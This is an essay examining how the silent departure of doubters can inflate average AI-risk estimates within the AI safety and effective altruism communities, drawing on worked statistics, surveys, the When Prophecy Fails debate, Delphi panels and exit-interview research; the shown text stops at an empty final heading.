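A firm can't know what a departing customer was thinking either, but it can infer more than a research group can because it has enough customers to learn from the rate at which they leave.

In the example, a community with no doubters would lose 15 per cent of its members a year, and one in which a fifth of the members doubt would lose 18 per cent. So a loss of faith by one member in five shows up as a difference of three percentage points. In a group of 100 people, that is 18 leavers instead of 15. To judge whether such a difference means anything, statisticians compare it with the standard error, a measure of how much a rate typically varies by chance:

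standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the usual rate of leaving and n the number of members. With p at 0.15 and n at 100, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, which is more than the difference. A group of 100 with no doubters at all would lose 18 or more people in nearly one year out of four, just by chance.

A firm with 100,000 customers and the same two rates would lose 18,000 instead of 15,000. The standard error is 0.11 percentage points, so the rise is about 27 standard errors, which rules out chance. The firm can also compare groups of customers. If the extra losses are all in the shops that changed their coffee supplier in March, the manager has a good idea of the cause without asking anyone. A group of 100 has only three extra leavers, too few to usefully compare this way.

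A change in the rate of leaving would be easier to detect across the whole AI safety field than in any one group. With the 1,100 full-time workers estimated in 2025, the standard error of the rate would be 1.1 percentage points. A three-point rise would be nearly three times that, which is large enough to notice if somebody kept count of the leavers. But the formula for the standard error assumes that people leave independently of one another. When a grant ends or an office closes, ten may leave together, so the rate varies more from year to year than the formula allows. Even a rise that was clearly real might come from higher salaries at AI companies.

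### The reasons people give for other people's departures

There is little evidence on how often doubt makes people leave. Most of it comes from the effective altruism movement, and the two most direct sources are several years old.

The movement's 2019 survey asked people who were still involved whether they knew anyone who had once been engaged and no longer was. Of the 1,553 who answered, 27 per cent did. The survey asked them to think of one such person, someone who might have been a good fit for the community, and to tick as many reasons for the loss of interest as applied. The 421 usable answers were spread fairly evenly:

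- lack of motivation or interest in the movement's ideas, 31 per cent
- bad experiences with other members, 30 per cent
- lack of concrete opportunities to act on the ideas, 28 per cent
- lack of a community or friends who shared the interest, 25 per cent
- a change in life circumstances, 21 per cent

The first of these comes closest to a changed belief, but it covers people who got bored as well as people who decided the ideas were false. The question was about effective altruism in general, which also includes global poverty and animal welfare, so even someone who left because they rejected its ideas may not have changed their mind about AI. Respondents were asked about people who would have fitted in, so the survey probably also left out many who had disagreed from the start, as its analysts acknowledged.

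Eighteen per cent of respondents said their own interest had fallen over the previous year, and the most common reason they gave was being too busy. About 12 per cent of their explanations cited a mismatch between the causes they cared about and those the movement favoured. But these people were still interested enough to fill in the questionnaire, and the survey could not reach those who had left for good.

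Not long afterwards, a staff member at one of the movement's support organisations interviewed about 20 people about why highly engaged members leave. Colleagues had recommended the interviewees as knowledgeable about retention, and each call lasted 30 minutes to an hour. The interviewer counted only reasons offered without prompting. Eleven people said that members couldn't find a way to contribute, seven mentioned a big life event after which people never came back, and five mentioned burnout or mental health. Nine gave reasons in a mixed category of cultural fit, interpersonal conflict and disagreement over causes. A breakdown requested by a reader showed that only one interviewee had raised disagreement over causes.

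The low figure of one in 20 may understate how many leavers had changed their minds. The interviewees were mostly explaining other people's behaviour, and several stressed that there is rarely a single cause. "Can't find a way to contribute" may also hide a change of belief. Someone who comes to think the risk from AI is small will find fewer ways to contribute to a movement that increasingly works on AI, and colleagues may notice only the unsuccessful job search.

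For an undergraduate thesis on changing values, a student interviewed eighteen members and asked what might make them leave. Fifteen mentioned losing their connection with the community, for instance by losing a job in it, moving to another city or falling out with people. The student asked for introductions to people who had left, but only two of those suggested agreed to an interview, and both were still heavily involved.

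A more recent survey covered related questions. It polled 398 people in the movement in December 2023 and January 2024, and found that 39 per cent had become less engaged over the past year and 29 per cent more. Of the 304 who explained what dissatisfied them, 16 per cent named too much attention to AI, existential risk or the long-term future as a very important reason. Some of them may have thought the risk from AI was small, and others may have thought it was large but still wanted more money for malaria. The survey also measured how many people had dropped the label but kept the beliefs. Thirty-one per cent had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, compared with 4 per cent who had stopped working on any of its projects.

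Data on AI safety workers are mostly about strain and jobs. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the researcher Spencer Greenberg described a survey of people who work on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and the interviewer, Rodriguez (2026), gives the sample as about 80. Forty-five per cent had considered cutting back or leaving because of the psychological challenges of the work. Fifty-nine per cent reported burnout, and 29 per cent hopelessness or depression. The survey measured distress but not changes in anyone's risk estimate, and hopelessness might equally come from thinking catastrophe nearly certain or from having grant applications rejected.

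Rejection is common enough to explain many departures. People who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number of people who worked full-time in the field the year before. Many fellowships last only a few months, and there cannot be permanent posts for everyone who finishes one. In 2024, MATS, one of the largest programmes, surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 78 per cent of the 72 who replied were still working on alignment. One respondent had applied for years to safety jobs compatible with their circumstances, found short-term grants too stressful, and was beginning to doubt that their contribution would make much difference. If that person later leaves, the cause will be something like despair about the job market.

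MATS asked alumni about jobs, publications and plans, but not about risk estimates or reasons for leaving the field. *Where do AI safety fellows go* covers more people, over 600 alumni of nine fellowships, but relies on their profiles, which list employers and not reasons for moving. According to the August 2026 essay on what happens after people enter the field, programmes count applications, completed fellowships and job placements, and have much weaker ways of noticing what happens later. Its author had seen people burn out and heard of others who suffered from bad management or a move that didn't suit their partner, but did not know how common such cases were.

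None of this evidence can supply the likelihood ratio. Estimating it would require finding out which members doubt the community's beliefs before anyone leaves, then tracking who does. But the evidence does show that ordinary reasons for leaving are common, which is enough to keep the ratio low.

### Colleagues who knew the leaver

An obvious objection is that people who work in a group of 20 can surely infer much more than the observer in the example, a stranger who knows only two percentages. They eat lunch with the leaver and know whether he or she had seemed tired, had been passed over for promotion or had started to criticize the group's papers.

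An observer can infer something about a leaver's beliefs, but mostly from evidence other than the departure. Suppose a colleague at first thinks it 20 per cent likely that the leaver doubts the community's estimate, then raises that to 60 per cent after often hearing the leaver question it. If doubters leave twice as often as others, the departure raises the probability to 75 per cent. The conversations multiplied the odds by six and the departure only doubled them, so the colleague learned mainly from what Hirschman calls voice.

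Insiders also know where the leaver went, which can be more informative than the departure itself. A researcher who moves to another safety group probably still believes in the danger, while one who turns down a safety job to join a bank may well have stopped believing in it. If doubters were ten times as likely as others to make that second move, it would raise the probability of doubt from 20 to 71 per cent. Joining a bank is less informative if the bank made the only offer, and when safety jobs are scarce, many people who still believe in the danger will end up at banks.

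Close colleagues' inferences also tend not to spread. The researcher's three friends may be fairly sure that the estimate had fallen to 3 per cent, while the other 1,100 people in the field know at most that somebody has changed jobs. The friends may not pass on their guess, since that would attribute to the researcher an opinion he or she chose not to publish. They may also guess wrong, because people who believe in a cause will find it more comfortable to blame exhaustion than disagreement.

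In the 2019 survey, 72 per cent of respondents who knew more than ten other members well enough to ask a favour also knew somebody who had left, so well-connected people do see departures. But respondents were much more likely to say they did not know the reason when the leaver had been among the most engaged members, who presumably had the most colleagues and friends in the movement.

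## What silent departures do to the average estimate

When a member leaves, the group's average no longer includes their estimate, whether or not colleagues learn why they left. In the group of ten, for example, the average rose from 27.3 to 30 per cent. In a larger community, the size of the shift depends on how much more often people with low estimates leave than others do.

### A hundred members, of whom 24 leave

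Suppose the 100 members of a community hold four estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century. Members with low estimates leave more often, because they see less reason to stay.

| Risk estimate | Members | Chance of leaving | Leavers | Stayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 30 | 30% | 9 | 21 |
| 30% | 30 | 10% | 3 | 27 |
| 70% | 20 | 10% | 2 | 18 |
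| All | 100 | 24% | 24 | 76 |

Before anyone leaves, the mean estimate is 26.4 per cent. The median, or middle estimate, is 20 per cent, halfway between the fiftieth member's 10 and the fifty-first member's 30. After the departures, the 76 stayers have a mean of 30.3 per cent and a median of 30, although nobody has changed their mind. The leavers' mean is 14.2 per cent, but nobody calculates it because the leavers aren't asked for their estimates.

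The general rule, for a group large enough that chance evens out, is

stayers' mean = old mean − Cov(x, h) / (1 − mean h)

where x is a member's estimate and h is that member's probability of leaving. Cov(x, h) is the covariance of the two, a measure of whether they rise and fall together. It equals the mean of x × h minus the product of their separate means.

Each member stays with probability 1 − h and so counts in the new average with that weight. The stayers' mean is therefore the mean of x(1 − h) divided by the mean of 1 − h. The numerator is the mean of x minus the mean of xh, and the mean of xh is the covariance of x and h plus the product of their means. Substituting this and dividing gives the rule.

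In the example, the mean of xh is 3.4 and the product of the means is 26.4 × 0.24, or about 6.3. The covariance is therefore −2.9, and dividing by 0.76 gives −3.9. Subtracting −3.9 raises the mean by 3.9 percentage points.

Turnover shifts the average estimate only if the probability of leaving varies with the estimate. If everyone in a field is equally likely to leave, the covariance between leaving and the estimate is zero, and the field could lose half its members every year without any drift in the average.

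The average estimate drifts down instead if the most worried people leave. If the chances of leaving in the table are reversed, so that half of those at 70 per cent leave and only a tenth of those at 2 per cent do, the mean falls to 21.5 per cent and the median to 10. An AI company whose most worried staff resign, as some have done publicly, will come to look calmer for the same reason. Some people in the safety field urge anyone who fears AI to stay out of ordinary AI research. A participant in one online discussion pointed out that if everyone took this advice, AI researchers would end up agreeing that there was nothing to fear.

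If people leave from both ends of the range, the mean may hardly move while the group comes to look closer to agreement than it was. Suppose half of those at 2 per cent and half of those at 70 per cent leave, along with a tenth of everyone else. The mean falls from 26.4 to 24.3 per cent, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the estimates spread, falls from 24 points to 21.

A single move can raise the average in two groups. If a researcher whose estimate is 20 per cent leaves a safety group averaging 30 per cent for a company averaging 5 per cent, both averages rise. Anyone tracking the two groups separately would see alarm growing in both, though no one had become more alarmed.

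The rates in the table are steep, and milder ones cause much less drift. An example is the community of 1,000 in which a fifth of the members are doubters who leave twice as often as the rest. If the doubters put the risk at 3 per cent and the others put it at 30, a year's departures raise the mean from 24.6 to 25.4 per cent, a change too small for anyone to notice in a survey.

The drift accumulates, and recruitment slows it but doesn't undo it. Even if newcomers replace every leaver and hold the same mix of views as the original members, the mean still climbs, because people with high estimates stay longer and make up a growing share of the membership. In the milder case it eventually settles at 27 per cent, which is 2.4 points above where it started. With the steep rates in the table it settles at 37.6 per cent, more than 11 points too high. Moderate selective attrition alone therefore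 can't explain a very large gap between a community and the rest of the world.

### Evaporative cooling

Conversation among those who stay might add to this effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose own estimates are among the highest in the field, combined the two effects under a name taken from physics. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by holding it in a trap whose walls are a little too high for an average atom to get over. Occasionally an unusually fast atom escapes with more than its share of the energy, so the remaining atoms are colder on average. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), he suggested that sceptics leave a group in much the same way after a shock, such as a failed prophecy or a scandal about the founder, and that the group then becomes more fanatical.

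The argument so far is arithmetic. But Yudkowsky added that the sceptics had been restraining the others. Once they leave, the discussion is between the extreme and the slightly less extreme, and undecided members hear only one side. This effect depends on people changing their minds, so it is a psychological claim that requires separate evidence.

The evidence in the essay is anecdotal. When followers of the novelist Ayn Rand learned of her long affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden, many joined him in a looser version of her philosophy, and the institute named after her is, by reputation, stricter than the original circle. On a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to enhance human beings through technology, a few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of the libertarians left or stopped posting, and the list moved well to the left. In both cases, selective departure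 could have produced the whole change, and it's hard to tell whether anyone who remained became more extreme.

In the 100-member community, one round of departures might lead to another. At the start, a member whose estimate is 10 per cent is 16 points below the average, and a fifth of the members are more sceptical. After the departures, the same member is 20 points below the average, and only about an eighth are more sceptical. The member's estimate is now more unusual though it hasn't changed, and he or she may feel less comfortable in the community. Yudkowsky gave this as a reason to tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified, since expelling the current outliers turns somebody else into the outlier. He also saw some use in keeping an articulate contrarian around, because milder critics look reasonable by comparison, though he admitted that this theory had not served him especially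 well as a moderator.

He also saw a case for exclusion. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that a science makes real progress only once its members share a technical language and stop explaining themselves to outsiders. One of Yudkowsky's readers concluded from this that a group without dissenters will move faster, whether in the right direction or the wrong one.

### The flying saucers that did not come

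The essay took its main example from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers joined the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. Martin predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue the faithful beforehand. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. According to the book, the committed members then believed more firmly than before and began seeking converts. The psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when facts contradict a belief they have sacrificed a lot for. Yudkowsky proposed evaporative cooling as another explanation, and noted that one member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land.

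It now seems doubtful that there was anything to explain. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the group had sought converts energetically before the predicted date and gave up soon after it. Martin's followers had placed her prophecy in a magazine, planned a book and lectured visiting teenagers. An observer who called on Christmas Day found no recruiting. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up, and she never defended the prediction in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

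The observers had also interfered. Martin regarded one of them, Riecken, as a spiritual authority. When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked her first explanation and left the house, then came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Only then did she write the message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

The book's figures support one part of the cooling story. Of 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, the psychologists counted eight as heavily committed and seven as somewhat doubtful, and thought the other 18 could hardly be called members. Several people drifted away before the final deadline, including a new follower who went for a drink with her boyfriend and never returned. So the less committed probably left first. But the people who remained did not become a lasting core, because the group broke up. Festinger's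 1957 retelling left out the doubters and described 25 to 30 people who had believed completely.

Later researchers who observed other doomsday groups mostly did not find what Festinger had described. A failed prediction reduced the size, conviction and enthusiasm of a Baha'i group, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that recruitment suffered. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, disputes the common view among scholars of religion that such groups usually survive. That view rests largely on retrospective studies, and surviving groups are easier to find than groups that have disappeared, so it has the same bias as an average taken only over the people who stayed in a community. Of five groups that an influential review counted as survivors, two had disintegrated at once, one had lost many members, and the fate of another was impossible to verify.

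In an online discussion of the archival paper, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, one reader objected that evidence of interference does not show that the psychologists knew their main claims to be false. The reader suspected that the paper somewhat oversold its case, but had not consulted the documents. Martin and her closest followers also kept believing in extraterrestrials, so they gave up one prophecy but kept their worldview. Still, the group did not survive in a more fanatical form, so evaporative cooling has lost its best-known illustration. The arithmetic of selective attrition does not depend on this example, but the further claim that stayers radicalise one another once the sceptics have left has lost much of its support.

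### Dropouts from expert panels and simulated groups

Expert panels offer a better test than cults, because their organisers have everyone's answers from before anyone leaves. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, seeing a summary of the group's answers after each one. Departures alone can make the answers converge, though organisers tend to take convergence as a sign that the experts have learned from one another. Suppose a panel counts a statement as agreed when 80 per cent accept it, and 14 of 20 experts (70 per cent) do so in the first round. If three of the six dissenters don't return for the second round and everyone else gives the same answer as before, acceptance rises to 14 of 17, or 82 per cent, and the panel reports a consensus.

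Michael Bardecki reported in 1984 that panellists with extreme views were more likely to drop out of a Delphi study than those near the group's average. Gene Rowe and George Wright, who reviewed research on the method in 1999, thought this suggested that some of the agreement in Delphi studies comes from attrition. They noted that Bardecki had not described the study fully, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size. If dropouts come from both extremes, the panel's average may be about right while its apparent agreement is too strong.

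*Opinion dynamics on a group structured adaptive network* (Gargiulo and Huet, 2009) simulates people who can leave a group they disagree with and join another. The simulation puts 5,000 people at random into 500 groups and gives each person an opinion between 0 and 1. At every step, each person is equally likely to talk to someone or to reconsider their group. Two people who talk both adopt the average of their opinions, but only if those opinions already differ by less than a set tolerance. A person whose opinion differs from their group's average by more than that tolerance moves to another group where they have a contact, and is more likely to choose one whose average is close to their own opinion.

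When people could change groups, a tolerance of 0.3 was enough for the whole population to reach one opinion, compared with about 0.5 when they could not. People at the extremes, who would otherwise have had no one close enough in opinion to talk to, could move to a group that gradually drew them towards the centre. Exit can therefore help to persuade the person who leaves, provided they keep discussing the subject elsewhere.

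With a tolerance of 0.1, by contrast, almost half the groups shrank to a single member. Most of the groups that formed were small and had extreme opinions, while a few moderate ones grew very large. In 97.6 per cent of groups everyone held nearly the same view, so a member would have seen agreement nearly everywhere, yet the population was split into as many camps as it would have been without any groups.

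Gargiulo and Huet (2010), in *How opinion dynamics generates group hierarchies*, traced how this happens. All the groups start with averages near the middle, but by chance some lean slightly one way. People with extreme opinions move to groups that lean in their direction, which makes those groups lean further, and the groups they left shift the opposite way. Each departure makes two groups more extreme, much as the researcher's move to a company raised two averages. Below a tolerance of about 0.1, the groups never settled, and people kept moving between them long after their opinions had stopped changing.

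These results come from assumptions about behaviour, not observations of it, and the researchers explored only a few of the possible settings. The simulated people also never stop having opinions or lose touch with everybody, whereas someone who leaves AI safety to work at a bank might. The simulations do show that a group can be nearly unanimous however much disagreement there is outside it.

### Five steps, each of which most people accept

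People can also leave an argument without ever having joined a group. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell on how this misleads those who remain. Someone hears an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of charitable money, along with a first round of arguments. How convincing the arguments seem depends partly on their quality and partly on chance. Listeners who find them weak lose interest, while those who find them promising raise a few objections and hear a second round in reply. After several rounds, most of the people who have studied the matter in depth believe the claim, because the others lost interest earlier.

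Suppose the case for a high risk estimate has five steps, and each step convinces 70 per cent of the people still listening.

| Step | People who hear it | People who reject it and leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 103 |
| 5 | 240 | 72 |

That leaves 168 people, or 17 per cent of the audience, all of them believers. They can truthfully say that everyone who accepted the first four steps and heard the fifth either agrees with them or rejected only the last step. They can also answer any particular sceptic. Someone who left at the second step rejected a claim that 70 per cent of listeners accepted, and all the remaining believers think they can rebut that person's objection. The 832 sceptics are a large majority, but they are outnumbered at each step because they disagree about what is wrong with the argument.

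The claim could still be true. If the argument were better, so that 80 per cent accepted each step, 33 per cent of the audience would reach the end, and they would all be believers too. We should expect unanimity at the end in either case, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and an observer learns almost nothing from it. The share of people who reach the end is more informative, but no one records it.

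A member of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, applied Trammell's point to estimates of AI catastrophe as high as 80 per cent by 2070. A small, clever community has spent years developing reasons to fear advanced AI, and no comparable community has spent as long on reasons not to. Someone who hears the case and puts the danger at less than one in a million is unlikely to spend a career arguing against it. The best sceptical arguments may therefore not exist yet, because the people who could have developed them are working on other things. In a discussion among the forecasters, one compared this to the position of Christian apologists, who can sincerely feel that they have answered every common objection because far more people work full-time on apologetics than on criticising it.

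The forecaster who made the argument still put the chance of catastrophe at about 10 per cent, and so was arguing for discounting very high estimates, not for ignoring the danger. Another participant conceded that a correct theory would look the same from outside in its early, unpopular years.

A good reply is that anyone can read what the critics have written. Raemon, a commenter on Noosphere89's post, at first distrusted the case for AI risk because clever people might argue him into something untrue. Over four years he read the published objections, and many of the critics seemed not to have understood the main points, which made him take the risk more seriously. He has since found critics who engage with most of the main points, and he thinks some offer useful ways of reframing the problem, but none has persuaded him that the danger is small. Noosphere89 agreed that poor objections are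 evidence for the claim but thought that selection limits how much anyone can learn from them.

Reading the critics is much better than counting them, since an objection can be sound however few people hold it. But readers can judge only the objections that someone wrote down. If ten people could each have produced a strong objection after a year's work, but all left after an afternoon, only their first impressions would remain, and experienced members would find those easy to rebut. A defender of high estimates replied that the debate is now old enough for most important objections to have come up, and that society's pressure to dismiss the danger as science fiction is stronger than any pressure inside the field to believe in it. That may well be right, but it's hard to check because it's a judgment about arguments nobody has made.

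### Safety researchers compared with other AI experts

Estimates inside the safety field are higher than those outside it, as we would expect from selective attrition. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked people who worked on long-term risks from AI how likely it was that such risks would drastically reduce the value of the future. The 44 who replied gave median answers of 20 and 30 per cent to two versions of the question. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for instance through human extinction, was 5 per cent, and their mean was 14 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap is only approximate.

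A newer survey put the same questions to both groups, though about attitudes and not probabilities. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety and received 111 replies. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for four of them:

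| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Human-level AI is too far off to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always switch off an AI that misbehaves | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differ sharply on whether people overstate the risks and much less on whether researchers should be concerned about them. But the sample had only ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. All nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of the ten rated the statements. The response rate was 10 per cent, so the people who answered may also have had stronger views than those who didn't.

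Even a perfect survey would leave the cause of the gap open. Suppose 100 safety researchers have an average estimate of 30 per cent, while other AI researchers average 10. At least four histories would produce these figures:

- Selective entry. The 100 already averaged 30 per cent when they joined, and chose the field for that reason.
- Selective exit. Two hundred people joined with an average of 18 per cent, and the 100 who later left had an average of 6.
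- Persuasion. The 100 joined with an average of 10 per cent and moved towards the view of their new colleagues.
- Better knowledge. The 100 joined with an average of 10 per cent and then learned facts about AI that other researchers don't know.

Several of these are probably true at once. Selection also affects the comparison group, since people who become worried about AI may leave ordinary AI research or never enter it.

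Field leans towards differences in knowledge as the explanation for differences in concern. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from the safety literature. Seventy per cent of the academics had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain common sub-goals, such as staying in operation, whatever their final aims. Field concludes that explaining such concepts clearly would be a good start. Yet Trammell's filter would produce the same correlation, because someone who finds the first arguments unconvincing does not read on and learn the terms. The safety researchers also knew less than the others about some technical tools of machine learning. Critics of high estimates argue that deep knowledge of how these systems work makes people less afraid, so each side can attribute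 the other's view to a lack of knowledge.

With records of members' estimates when they joined, while they stayed and after they left, a researcher could separate the effects of entry and exit from changes in members' own estimates. The records would not be enough to tell whether those changes came from knowledge or persuasion. A member whose estimate rose from 10 to 30 per cent over two years may have learned something important, or may only have picked up the figure from other members. To find out which, the researcher would have to examine the arguments that moved the estimate, or check whether the member had also become better at predicting what AI systems would do next.

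## What exit interviews reveal and conceal

Many employers already hold exit interviews, in which departing employees say, in conversation or occasionally in a questionnaire, why they are leaving and what they think of the place. In Hirschman's terms, the employer is asking for voice at the moment of exit, hoping to find the fault before anyone else leaves because of it. Employers also use the meeting to try one last time to keep the employee, to get their keys back and to part on good terms.

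Harvard Business Review's *Making Exit Interviews Count* (2016) draws on a survey of 188 executives and interviews with 32 senior leaders, who together represented 210 organisations. About three-quarters of the organisations interviewed at least some leavers. The personnel department usually conducted the interviews, but in 19 per cent of cases the leaver's supervisor did, and 1 per cent used outside consultants.

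The article opens with exit interviews that worked. Four people had resigned within a year from a 17-person department of a financial services company, and all four told the interviewer that their manager lacked basic leadership skills. The executives concluded that the company was promoting people for technical ability alone, and they changed its promotion policy. A count of resignations would have led them to the department but not to the policy. Such successes seem to be uncommon, though. Fewer than a third of the executives whose companies held exit interviews could name any action the company had taken as a result of one.

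### The same question some months later

Leavers' stated reasons are hard to check because usually nobody else knows why they left. Researchers have mostly tried to check them by asking the same people again later, when they have less to lose, and comparing the answers.

In 1969, Joel Lefkowitz and Myron Katz used a questionnaire to survey former employees several months after they had left. According to *Exit Interviews 2024*, a guide for employers, 59 per cent gave different reasons for leaving from those in their exit interviews. König, Richter and Isak, in *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints*, add that the leavers seemed to have withheld opinions in the interview and shifted their reasons towards socially acceptable ones.

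J. R. Hinrichs, writing in the 1970s, compared the reasons professional employees gave for resigning in three settings: exit interviews by management, exit interviews by an outside consultant, and a questionnaire that the personnel department posted later. *Assessing Intended Employee Behavior in Exit Interviews* (Giacalone, DiBattista and Duhon, 1988) reports that over three successive years, the tallies of reasons from management's interviews and from the questionnaire did not correlate significantly. If leavers had only been careless, many of their errors would have cancelled out in the totals. But such tallies have few categories, so even a fairly strong correlation might not have reached significance.

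König and colleagues list two more American studies that found distortion. Zarandona and Camuso (1985) connected it with fear of retribution, and Feinberg and Jeppeson (2000) studied retailing.

Campion (1991), in *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, studied people who had left a university's staff in 1987. For each departure, a supervisor had recorded a single reason on a form. Campion wrote to the leavers 3 to 15 months afterwards and told them not to feel bound by what they had said at the time. In the 278 cases where everyone answered, supervisors had recorded dissatisfaction with supervision on the form once, while the leavers gave it as a reason about 44 times, or in roughly one case in six. Supervisors had to write an explanation if they chose that reason on the form, which may have put some of them off. But they also filled in a questionnaire for Campion that had no such requirement,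 and still mentioned it only once.

The main evidence that exit interviews are reliable comes from the management researcher Brooks Holtom. According to *Making Exit Interviews Work*, an article from SHRM, an American association of personnel managers, Holtom took a year's exit interviews from a retail bank and a government agency and followed up 125 of the leavers after three to six months. About 70 per cent gave the same main reason as in their exit interview, and the leavers' top three reasons overlapped by 90 per cent.

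Part of the conflict may come from how researchers count agreement. In Campion's data, at least one reason on the form matched the leaver's own account in 71 per cent of cases, but all the reasons matched in only 37 per cent. Agreement is also an imperfect test of truth. Someone who blamed the salary on the last day may blame it again six months later if they still want a reference, while a leaver who changes the answer may have thought harder about it in the meantime. Holtom's result makes it difficult to dismiss exit interviews as worthless, but none of these studies could establish why anyone had really left.

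In *Are people during exit surveys more honest in their responses*, the personnel-data analyst Stehlík (2024) compared exit answers with what the same people had said while they still worked there. Leavers who named their direct manager as the main reason for going had rated that manager lower in their last staff survey than other leavers had rated theirs, but the difference was smaller when the survey was further in the past. Leavers who blamed inflexible working arrangements or poor career prospects showed almost no such decline. One explanation is that employees disguise their opinion of a manager until they have decided to go, in which case the exit answer is the more honest of the two. Another is that people fall out with managers suddenly. Stehlík gives no sample size and urges caution, but the comparison is a reminder that people who stay also have reasons to be guarded.

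### A true reason and a polite one

When Nicole Etolen left her job as a clerk at a large office supply shop, she told her employer that she couldn't handle the cranky customers. The real reason was that the shop had trained her badly, which she kept from her employer because she didn't want to get anyone into trouble. Her employer also didn't learn why the customers were cranky. She told SHRM that the goods they wanted were locked in a back room and, when somebody finally came with the key, were often out of stock.

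Her answer was true but incomplete. Most people who leave a job have more than one reason, so they can nearly always give one that offends nobody. They have little to gain by mentioning the others, since any improvement will benefit the people who stay, and they may lose a reference or a friend.

Giacalone and colleagues asked 99 employees in Rhode Island and Massachusetts to rate twelve aspects of their jobs and to say, from 1 to 5, how fully they would express their feelings about each in an exit interview. People with a good opinion of their immediate supervisor averaged 4.26 on that subject, and people with a poorer opinion averaged 3.48. The gap was widest among managers, at 4.56 against 3.22. There was no significant difference for pay, which helps explain why it is a convenient reason to give for leaving. None of the 99 was leaving, so the study measured what people expected to do.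 If they behaved as they expected, an employer would hear praise more readily than criticism, especially from senior staff.

For *Exit Interviews*, Johns observed the exit interviews of ten editorial staff at the Sydney office of a large publisher and then talked to each of them separately. All ten had taken care to leave on good terms. One wanted the manager as a referee, another thought she might come back, and all of them worried about how their comments might affect colleagues who remained. Even so, seven considered the interview an effective way to raise complaints. Johns worked in the department that ran the interviews, so the ten may have been careful in the second conversation as well.

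Personnel staff are more trusting. Johns's *Human Resource Practitioners' Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process*, a survey of 57 of them in Australia, found that about 90 per cent thought leavers answered honestly. Some leavers do, out of gratitude or because they are angry enough not to care. One woman told SHRM that when a personnel officer suggested she was leaving for a shorter commute, she spent 20 minutes listing what was wrong with the firm, including the lighting.

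König and colleagues advise employers to keep holding exit interviews to leave a good impression, but not to rely on them to learn why people leave. They surveyed 164 Germans who had resigned, of whom 67 had had an exit interview, usually with their direct supervisor. Those interviewed felt more attached to their former employer and had been less inclined to complain about it, scoring 2.03 on a five-point scale against 2.30 for the others. A belief community should be wary of this benefit, because an interview that soothes a doubter may prevent public criticism that would have told the community more. But the survey can't show that the interviews caused the goodwill. People who had resigned courteously were more likely to get an interview (60 out of 131, compared with 7 out of 33 of the rest), and they may have been less inclined to complain anyway.

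### Leaving one employer or a whole field

An office clerk can find a new employer who has never met the old supervisor, but this is harder for a researcher who stays in AI safety, where funders, referees and friends overlap. The reasons for discretion that Johns heard in Sydney should therefore be stronger in AI safety. A promise of confidentiality from one organisation also offers less protection when its staff socialise with people from all the others.

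A researcher who no longer believes in the danger and is leaving to work at a bank needs few references from the safety field. Those whose answers would be most informative may therefore have the least to fear professionally from answering candidly, though they still have friends in the field and may want to return.

The other is that a risk estimate accuses nobody of bad behaviour. Skeaton and Ford (2018), in *Exit Interviews*, found that people regard interpersonal problems as more sensitive and threatening than job circumstances, and are less likely to disclose them. "I now think the risk is 3 per cent" is easier to say than "my manager is a bully". But the estimate is still not a neutral remark in a group whose grant depends on the danger being large, because it implies that everyone's work matters less than they believe. The workplace studies examined reasons for leaving, not probabilities,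 so they can't show how far leavers would shade an estimate.

We can at least calculate how much the shading would distort the average. In the community of 100 with 24 leavers, the average estimate of the risk was 26.4 per cent before anyone left and 30.3 per cent among the stayers. Ten of the leavers put the risk at 2 per cent. The table shows how the average of the answers an interviewer would collect from leavers and stayers together depends on what those ten do, assuming everyone else answers truthfully.

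| What the ten leavers at 2% do | Average of all answers |
|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 26.4% |
| Say 10% to be polite | 27.2% |
| Refuse to answer | 29.1% |
| (Nobody interviews any leavers) | 30.3% |

The average moves by nearly three points if the ten doubters refuse to answer, but by less than one if they answer with polite exaggeration. For estimating the average, then, it matters more that doubters answer than that they are completely candid. Getting them to answer may be difficult, as the student who tried to interview people who had left effective altruism found.

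### What to ask, and when

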